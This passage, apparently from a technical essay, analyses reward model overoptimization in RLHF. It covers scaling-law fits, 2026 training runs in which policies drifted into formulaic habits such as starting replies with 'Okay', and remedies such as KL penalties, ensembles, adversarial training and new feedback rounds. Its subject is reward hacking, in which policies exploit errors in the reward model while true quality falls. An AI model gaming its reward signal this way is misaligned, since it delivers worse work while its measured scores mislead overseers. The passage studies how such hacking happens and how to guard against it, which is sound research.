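$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0, \qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Beyond the peak, the gold score falls until it returns to its starting value. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, this happens at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it happens at $e$ times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. If the formulas still hold that far out, optimizing past this point makes the policy worse than it was before any optimization.

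The following table uses invented coefficients to show what happens when $\beta$ falls by a fifth.

| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-$n$ | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

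For best-of-$n$, the peak moves from about 150 samples to about 1,400. In reinforcement learning, the KL divergence at the peak nearly triples. The rows for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, and some of the policy's movement is unrelated to the reward.

A larger reward model has much the same effect as the lower $\beta$ in the table. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of all sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew, so with larger reward models the gold score peaked higher and at a greater KL divergence. Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

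Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients didn't follow as clear a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, because the repeated labels added no new information about the gold score.

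### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, as in the earlier example with 1,000 options. In that example, the option with the highest score was worth only half its score, but a higher score still meant a higher expected value. With errors of this kind, selecting harder for the reward model's score would raise the gold score by less than the reward model's score, but would never lower it on average.

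Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then produces answers so long that the extra words no longer help, a problem the researchers had seen in other experiments.

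For a single question, the gold score can change irregularly as the number of samples grows. One of the paper's examples is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 samples, a very small reward model gives the highest score to "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top-scoring answer is a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it is a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

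The gold model thus scores the pothole slightly above the correct answer, so it is itself an imperfect surrogate for human judgment. The experiment still tests what happens when one function stands in for another, but we can infer less from its results about human raters. All of the reward models also have the same basic architecture, so their errors may be correlated. If the gold model shares some of a smaller model's errors, the gold score won't show the overoptimization that those errors cause.

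The pattern also appears in methods that train the policy directly on recorded preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too when the gold score is replaced by the policy's win rate against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4. The fit had about half the error of a quadratic function of KL divergence.

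### How much more data helps

Collecting more comparisons in advance postpones the peak, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model. Suppose the true values of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowledge of these values, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. If the policy's KL divergence is at most $K$, its expected gain over the starting policy is at most

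$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ grows in proportion to $d$, like the first term in the formulas above. The part with $M$ arises because the comparisons include at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any other answer, whose expected value stays at the average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the maximum of many normal variables grows very slowly with their number.

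With $p = 1$ and no limit on $K$, the gain is at most $3.8\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and at most $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment with newer models. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the fitted reward models had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. For each number of comparisons $M$, from 600 to 300,000, they looked for the $n$ up to 8,192 that gave best-of-$n$ sampling its highest gold score. That score was roughly a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$. With error-free labels, this curve explained at least 97% of the variation.

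The experiment rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. The exact form is less certain, since $\log M$ fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest reward model. The theory also leaves out most of what makes a reward model useful: similar answers tend to have similar values, so one comparison can inform many predictions. The experiment covers only selecting and reweighting the starting policy's answers, not training a policy that could move to answers the starting policy would almost never give.

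Still, the result fits the proof of the regret bound, which depends on where the queries are made. Here every comparison is between two of the starting policy's answers, so the pairs don't depend on what the optimizer later favors.

### Two training runs from 2026

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a much more capable policy than Gao and colleagues had. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an already post-trained language model, for 200 steps against a fixed reward model. Each step used 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 prompts, and made the answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely, so the reward model scored about 100,000 answers per run.

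In one run, the policy learned to reply to patients as a clinical counselor, with a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the other, it learned to write short stories, with a reward model fitted to people's preferences between stories.

Baldo and colleagues measured true quality with two benchmarks. For counseling, a language model plays 50 patients, each of whom talks with the policy for ten turns, and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6. For writing, a judge model rates 96 stories out of 100. The main judge was GLM 5.2, and two other models also rated the counseling conversations.

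| Task | Judge | Highest score during training | Score after 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counseling | GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.54 |
| Counseling | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.36 |
| Writing | GLM 5.2 | 58.9 | 54.8 |

The reward model's score kept rising in both runs. The three judges agreed, so the fall in counseling is unlikely to come from one judge's unusual preferences. But all three rated the same conversations with the same simulated patients, and language models may share preferences that people don't have. Each task also had only one such run.

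Some of the changes are visible without a judge. At the start almost no counseling replies began with "Okay", and by the end about 60% did. By the end of the writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's reasoning also changed, although the reward model didn't score it. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

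In one example from the counseling conversations, the counselor had asked whether the patient managed to pause before reacting to irritation, and the patient answered that it "kinda took over". The trained policy's reply began with "Okay", retold the patient's week at length, brought up a family brunch that morning, and suggested three exercises before asking another question. Each of these might be fine in a particular reply, and a psychologist comparing two replies might well prefer the more elaborate one.

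The ratings similarly show that the policy mostly became formulaic, while its clinical judgment suffered much less. All five criteria in the counseling benchmark fell from their level at the peak, but about half of the total loss came from the criterion for natural, unrepetitive communication, which dropped from 3.29 to an average of 2.52 late in the run. Clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

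This kind of failure differs somewhat from an overestimate at a single point, like the one with sensor C. Starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless once but becomes a problem when most replies do it. Scoring each reply separately can't detect this repetition, whether a reward model or a person does the scoring. A rating would have to cover several replies together to count as a query of the true objective here.

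Baldo and colleagues tried a partial remedy in another counseling run. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward model scored the later replies with the earlier ones as context. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Retraining the reward model on the patterns they had found also didn't prevent a decline, as a later section describes.

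Optimizing the fixed reward model helped for part of each run, and a developer who stopped at the peak would keep the benefit. But the reward model's score rises both before and after the peak, so a developer can't use it to tell when to stop. Baldo and colleagues located the peak with their benchmarks. Gao and colleagues' formulas can predict a peak, but fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores from already optimized policies.

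## Can caution replace new queries?

Without scores from the true objective, a developer can't find its peak, but she can still try to keep the optimizer away from the model's errors. Researchers have lowered the model's predictions, penalized movement away from the starting policy, combined several models, and trained models on inputs designed to fool them. These methods don't require new scores, but each relies on an assumption about where the errors are or how large they can get.

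### Lowering the predictions the optimizer seeks out

Trabucco and colleagues designed their conservative objective models to stop a surrogate from overrating designs outside its data. During training, a search starts from designs in the data and takes 50 gradient steps toward higher predictions, just as the optimizer will do later. Training lowers the predictions where the search ends and raises them on the data, and then the search runs again on the updated model. If $\hat f$ is the surrogate, $D$ the data and $q$ the distribution of the search's endpoints, the training loss is

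$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] + w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\hat f(x)]\Big),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the caution.

A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the surrogate could take any value at each design, independently of the others. If a design with score $y$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of the data and $q(x)$ of the endpoints, the loss is smallest at

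$$\hat f(x) = y - w\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right).$$

With $w = 0.5$, the prediction falls by 1 for a design that makes up 10% of the data and 30% of the endpoints. The size of this correction depends on how often the search reaches the design, not on whether the prediction there was wrong, since the old data don't show that.

For a design outside the data, $p(x)$ is zero and the prediction could fall without limit. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust $w$ during training, aiming only to keep the average prediction at the endpoints no more than a set amount above the average on the data. For continuous designs, that amount is half a standard deviation of the scores.

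They also prove that if $w$ is large enough, the predictions at the endpoints are on average no higher than the true values. The proof assumes that the true objective changes by at most some fixed amount per unit of distance, so a design close to a good one can't be very bad. If the surrogate's predictions fall faster than the true objective can, they will be too low. But this maximum rate can't be determined from the data, and the automatic adjustment of $w$ doesn't use it. For the D'Kitty robot, where a small change to one leg can ruin the design, the rate may be very high.

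In the benchmark, the best of 128 conservative designs beat the best old design on all seven tasks, which no other method in the comparison managed. The median design is a better guide for an engineer who can't test any of them. These are the medians on six of the tasks:

| Task | Best old design | Median, plain gradient ascent | Median, conservative model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of the Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
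| Shape of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA that binds a certain protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA with high ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

Caution helped a lot on the three robot tasks, where plain gradient ascent did badly, although two of the medians were still below the best old design. On superconductors and binding DNA, plain gradient ascent worked well, and caution removed most or all of the improvement. The conservative model was also much less sensitive to the number of search steps.

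Newer methods now outperform conservative objective models. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 methods on six tasks. Conservative objective models have an average rank of 15.3, slightly worse than plain gradient ascent at 14.0. They score far higher than gradient ascent on the Ant robot task (0.878 against 0.293), but lower on choosing the mix of training data for a language model (0.815 against 0.998, with 1.000 for the best old mix).

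Yang and colleagues' method has an average rank of 2.8. Its surrogate predicts a distribution of scores, and training pushes the mean down and the standard deviation up for designs whose nearest neighbours in the data are far away. The optimizer then maximizes the lower end of the band, which is pessimism in the sense used earlier. The distance penalty contributes little, since leaving it out lowers the Ant score only from 0.978 to 0.952. Training applies the penalty only to designs in the dataset, so its effect on distant designs depends on how the network extrapolates. As before, these scores are for the best of 128 designs after a round of true evaluations.

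### Staying close to the starting policy

The KL penalty is the usual form of caution in RLHF. The best policy under it is $\pi_\tau(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\tau}$. The penalty changes how strongly the scores affect the policy but doesn't change their order. If a bad answer has the highest score, its probability still grows by the largest factor.

We can work out when a weaker penalty helps. Differentiating the policy's average true value with respect to $1/\tau$ gives

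$$\frac{d}{d(1/\tau)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\tau}[f(x)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{x\sim\pi_\tau}\big(f(x),\,r(x)\big).$$

Weakening the penalty improves the true objective as long as the current policy's higher-scoring answers still tend to be better, meaning that the covariance between score and true quality across its answers is positive. In the earlier model of rare bad outputs, this covariance is negative from the start, so any optimization does harm. In other cases, it is best to stop when the covariance reaches zero. Estimating the covariance requires true scores for the current policy's answers.

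Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the KL penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have. It also raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty is a convenient way to limit how far the policy moves, but it doesn't improve the gold score at that distance.

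The penalty also measures distance from the starting policy, whereas the reward model's errors depend on distance from its training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the answers in preference data generally come from other models, so a policy can stay close to where it started and still be far from the reward model's training data.

Even a tiny KL divergence may allow a very large error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as the true value plus an error, and examine how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ as $t$ grows.

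Suppose a policy behaves normally, except that it picks an answer scoring above $t$ a fraction $10/t$ of the time. This raises its average score by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, exceeding $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and when they are not, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Score threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
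| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score requires less KL divergence as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that in such cases some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the true values are light-tailed, the average true value of these policies is no higher than that of the starting policy.

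The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed $\tau$, the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, which could leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a target value, as some developers do. Capping the reward prevents the problem but can introduce its own error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to keep a huge loss from getting larger.

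They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Both models' scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. For random text, one model's scores also looked roughly normal, but the other's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about two small models from 2023, but no search could cover more than a tiny fraction of possible texts.

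Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true values are unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there were not independent of the true value.

Selecting answers by their reward model scores can fail even if the errors average to zero at every true value. In one of their examples, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores exceptional answers exactly, but its scores for answers with true values between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. An extremely high score then almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because answers that are truly that good are much rarer. However high the score, the answer's true value is unlikely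 to be above 1.

### Asking several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ and reward the policy only for answers they agree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

$$\bar r(x) = \frac1k\sum_i r_i(x), \qquad \min_i r_i(x), \qquad \bar r(x) - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(r_i(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2.$$

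These are the average, the worst case, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The invented scores below show how they differ for five models with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | True value | Five scores | Average | Worst case | With variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 1 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Fools one model | 0 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
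| Fools every model | 0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

Averaging the models' predictions fails when one model makes a large enough mistake. Using the worst-case prediction or penalizing variance handles this well, but no rule helps when every model makes the same mistake.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller models. The models in each ensemble were trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They also tried mislabelling a quarter of the comparisons, since human annotators often disagree. With best-of-$n$ sampling up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimization under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty. Averaging still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

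Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after similar experiments with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on answers that models with different pretraining scored much lower.

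An ensemble therefore works better when its members differ in pretraining. On a summarization task, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the members of each ensemble shared pretraining.

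But the ensemble's members still shared some errors. When a policy was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members alone. In the preference data, the share was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers. These comparisons used the average score, so they don't directly show how the worst-case rule would have done, although the choice of rule generally made little difference in the other experiments.

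Eisenstein and colleagues offer an explanation based on earlier research. Networks trained on the same data tend to disagree about borderline cases, but far from the data they may all extrapolate in the same direction. By contrast, the standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a standard kernel grows with distance from the readings. In the sensor example, the band at C was wide because nobody had measured nearby. Five networks trained on the reading at A could all predict the same wrong temperature at C, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction was certain.

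Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model that merges several specialized parts, describes earlier methods that share most of one network or average the parameters of several. However, sharing more of the network also gives the members more errors in common.

### Training on inputs that fool the model

Adversarial training modifies an answer in a way that shouldn't improve it and penalizes the reward model if its score goes up. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used misspellings, swapped words and inserted unrelated sentences, among other changes. If $\tilde x$ is the modified version of $x$, most of their methods add a term proportional to

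$$\max\big(0,\; r(\tilde x) - r(x)\big)^2.$$

Unlike the other methods in this section, this one adds information about the true objective. A developer already knows that adding a random sentence about another subject doesn't improve an answer, so each answer modified this way serves as a comparison that no one has to label. The method assumes that the developer can anticipate the kinds of change the policy will exploit.

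Tamber and colleagues tested this by editing rejected answers until the reward model scored them above the preferred ones, with up to 512 edits. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred answers and checked whether the score rose.

| Attack | Success, ordinary reward model | Success, after combined adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
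| Token swaps guided by the model's gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by another model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The plausible word swaps still nearly always worked, although they took 83 edits on average instead of 49. None of the training methods tested against the word swaps had included them in training. Training against one kind of attack often did little to protect against another, and no method protected completely against any kind.

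The researchers then trained policies with 8 billion parameters against both kinds of reward model. Policies trained with the more robust reward models moved less from the starting policy, and a judge model preferred their answers about 46% of the time, against 39 to 43% for policies trained with the ordinary one. The improvement is real but small. Tamber and colleagues describe the smaller movement as consistent with less reward hacking, but they didn't track true quality during training, so we can't tell whether the robust reward models delayed its peak. The policies that Baldo and colleagues studied learned habits, such as starting most replies with "Okay", that don't resemble any of these attacks.

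### Can caution make things worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more cautious training on old data led to more reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on recorded preferences, with a coefficient $\beta$ controlling how strongly it was kept close to the starting policy. They then trained it further on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and checked its answers against the correct ones. They measured the damage by dividing the reward models' score and the true score by their starting values, then adding up how far the first rose above the second.

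| $\beta$ | Total damage | Disagreement between reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The damage does rise with $\beta$, but there are only three settings, all with the same policy and reward models, and no repeated runs are reported. Three numbers come out in increasing order one time in six by chance, so the reported significance level of $p < 0.05$ can't be right. The measure is also unstable. The total counts only the moments when the gap was positive, but for most of the training it was negative, meaning the rescaled reward-model score was below the rescaled true score. In the least cautious run, the gap fell as low as −3 million.

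The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of caution on the old data, because a higher $\beta$ increased the KL penalty in the later training too.

Sahoo and colleagues' measurements give little support to their explanation of the result. They propose that cautious training makes the policy's answers less varied and moves them away from the reward models' data, to where the models disagree and the policy can exploit them. But the variety of the policy's word choices was almost the same in all three settings, and the more cautious policies' answers were closer to the reward models' data. The proof in the appendix implies that a higher $\beta$ increases variety, the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support. Disagreement between the reward models did rise with $\beta$, but the researchers didn't vary it independently to see whether it caused the damage.

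The paradox is therefore an interesting hypothesis for now. Even if it is wrong, staying close to the starting policy in one stage of training does nothing to correct the reward model used in the next.

### What one reading would add

In the earlier example, option A's band runs from 0 to 4 and option B's from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose now that B is still worth 1 but A could be worth either 0 or 4, and that a reading again equals the true value.

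| Rule | Value obtained if A is worth 0 | Value obtained if A is worth 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the highest mean | 0 | 4 |
| Choose the highest lower end | 1 | 1 |
| Read A once, then choose the highest mean | 1 | 4 |

A penalty computed from the old data can avoid the loss in one case only by giving up the gain in the other. A new reading moves A's mean to 0.4 or 3.6, so the engineer can avoid the loss and keep the gain.

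In the benchmark, caution helped on the Ant robot task and hurt on the DNA-binding task. An engineer with only the old results couldn't have been sure whether caution would help or hurt, but testing a few of the proposed designs would have given her a good idea.

The comparison leaves out the risks of testing. Testing a DNA sequence that doesn't bind wastes some time and money, but testing a bad aircraft design could kill someone. When a single test is that dangerous, it can be right to choose the cautious option and give up possible gains.

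## Does new feedback during training repair the reward model?

Christiano and colleagues tested this on their game-playing agents and simulated robots. They normally collected comparisons throughout training. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons were of an untrained agent's behavior. They collected the rest as the agent learned, at a rate that fell by half over the first 5 million frames and to about a tenth of its initial value by the end. For the test, they instead collected all the comparisons at the start.

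The two versions had nearly the same number of labels (5,000 and 5,500 in the Atari games). The labels were equally accurate, because a program supplied them by preferring whichever clip earned more reward in the game itself. The versions differed only in when the labels were collected, and the agents with early labels did poorly. In Pong, some of them learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

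Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the situations an agent encounters change as it learns. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. The labels were correct, but they came from situations the trained agent no longer encountered. Accurate readings likewise help in the proof of the regret bound only if they come from the points the optimizer chooses.

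This case is extreme because the early clips showed an agent moving at random. A language model can already write decent answers before RLHF, so comparisons of its early answers cover more of what the trained policy will do.

### Feedback in rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their models roughly once a week. Their reward models had become less reliable at high scores, where there were few comparisons. A policy trained to get high scores produces the answers that are missing from such data. In each round they therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it and compare its answers, and added the new comparisons to the old ones before training a new reward model and policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so they gave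 the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

A controlled comparison tested whether the benefit came only from having more data. It used two policies with 52 billion parameters, trained on equally large datasets. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other had about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from models whose answers a reward model had already filtered, and 15,000 from policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This was a single pair of runs, but it agrees with the Atari result that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

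Each round also made the reward model's task harder, because it's harder to tell which of two answers is better when both are good. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out comparisons correctly for the early models' answers, 70% for the filtered answers and 67% for answers from trained policies. Crowdworkers' ratings improved a lot during training but still didn't match the reward models' predictions.

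New comparisons can correct only the errors that the raters' task exposes. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame this partly on how they collected data on harmful requests. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. The data therefore covered many bad replies but contained little about what an excellent one looks like, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have filled that gap.

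Wolf and colleagues studied the rounds in more detail, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the average gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the average stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score had narrowed. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but training it on only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse. The first round's reward model had just as many comparisons, but the new one did better because its comparisons came from a policy that had already been trained.

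The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores, because an average can hide large errors on the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence. This makes sense because each round is basic RLHF with a better but still fixed reward model, and a long enough run can take the policy beyond the new data.

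### A better reward model doesn't repair a damaged policy

In the results so far, each round started again from the policy before any RLHF. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, which saves computation. These policies often failed to recover from overoptimization. After a second round of overoptimization, their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. With the same method of combining old and new comparisons, policies that restarted each time improved in every round.

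In theory, a corrected reward model could undo the damage. In the earlier example, the surrogate gives bad answers +1, and training with $\tau = 0.1$ raises their share from one in a thousand to about 96%. Suppose new feedback corrects their score to −1, while good answers keep their score of 0. If we train the damaged policy with the KL penalty measured from that policy, the exact optimum divides the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, which returns their share to one in a thousand. Training the original policy on the corrected scores instead would reduce their share to about one in 22 million.

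Real training doesn't find the exact optimum, because it learns only from answers the policy gives. When good answers make up 4% of the damaged policy's output, a batch of 16 answers contains at least one about half the time. If their share has fallen to one in a million, training will almost never sample one, so even a correct reward model will have almost no good answers to reward. Wolf and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers.

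They also tried a compromise that starts each round from a weighted average of the previous policy's parameters before and after training. Results improved steadily on average, but the worst runs didn't recover with this method either. Restarting was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy had learned and limits how far later rounds can optimize it.

### New labels every 64 prompts

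*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested four schedules for collecting raters' comparisons of two answers to each prompt. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

| Variant | Source of the answers that raters compare | When the reward model and policy change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | The starting policy | After all the comparisons are in |
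| Periodic | The policy from the previous period | Every 25,600 comparisons, each time from their starting points |
| Online | The current policy | A small step after every 64 comparisons |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with pairs chosen to be informative | A small step after every 64 comparisons |

The information-directed variant adds 100 small networks to the reward model. Each predicts which of two answers would win a comparison, and each includes a random part that training never changes. For every prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and raters compare the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

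In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral". Here, disagreement among the networks determines which answers to ask about, whereas the ensembles in the previous section used it to steer a policy away from answers. Disagreement still doesn't reveal errors that all 100 networks share.

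With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed variant matched the offline one with 200,000, a measured tenfold gain. The paper also extrapolates from fitted curves to project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. A billion is 5,000 times as many comparisons as the largest dataset in the experiment.

This experiment used a large reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, instead of human raters. The model determined both the winner of each comparison and the final win rates against the starting policy. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently each variant learns a given function from comparisons, but the tenfold gain might be smaller or larger with human raters.

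The offline variant also had an advantage in this comparison that basic RLHF wouldn't provide. Asghari and colleagues saved its policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. Since the simulated rater stands in for the true objective, this amounts to stopping at the true peak. The gain therefore isn't simply the result of training the offline variant's policy for too long.

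Frequent labels weren't enough to keep training stable. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online methods got better for a while and then collapsed. They prevented this with a small change to the policy update. If the reward model gives answer $x$ a probability $p$ of beating answer $x'$, the update changes the probability of $x$ in proportion to

$$p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number they call an "affirmative nudge". Suppose $p$ is 0.6 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02. Without the nudge, training pushes the better answer up with a strength of 0.1 and the worse one down with the same strength. With it, the strengths are 0.12 and 0.08.

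The nudge contains no information about the true objective, yet it prevented the collapse without hurting performance the way a lower learning rate did. So at least part of the problem was in how the policy learned. A failure in online training doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model needs more labels.

### Retraining on known exploits

Baldo and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they retrained their counseling reward model. They already had a list of the habits their policy had picked up from the original model, and thousands of replies showing those habits. From these they built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the habits and the rejected one had at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

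The updated reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on it first improved on the counseling benchmark and then got worse, while its reward model score kept rising, as before. Most of the habits the policy picked up were different from the old ones. This resembles the earlier example of a thousand unrelated, overrated options, where the optimizer moves on to another overrated option after one is corrected.

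But the experiment is a weak test of new feedback, because no psychologist compared any of the new pairs. A language model labeled the replies that showed a listed habit. The preferred reply also had to be in the top quarter of the original reward model's scores. The new pairs therefore added information about the listed habits but otherwise tended to repeat the original reward model's preferences. If that model overrated a habit that wasn't on the list, the preferred replies probably showed it more often than usual.

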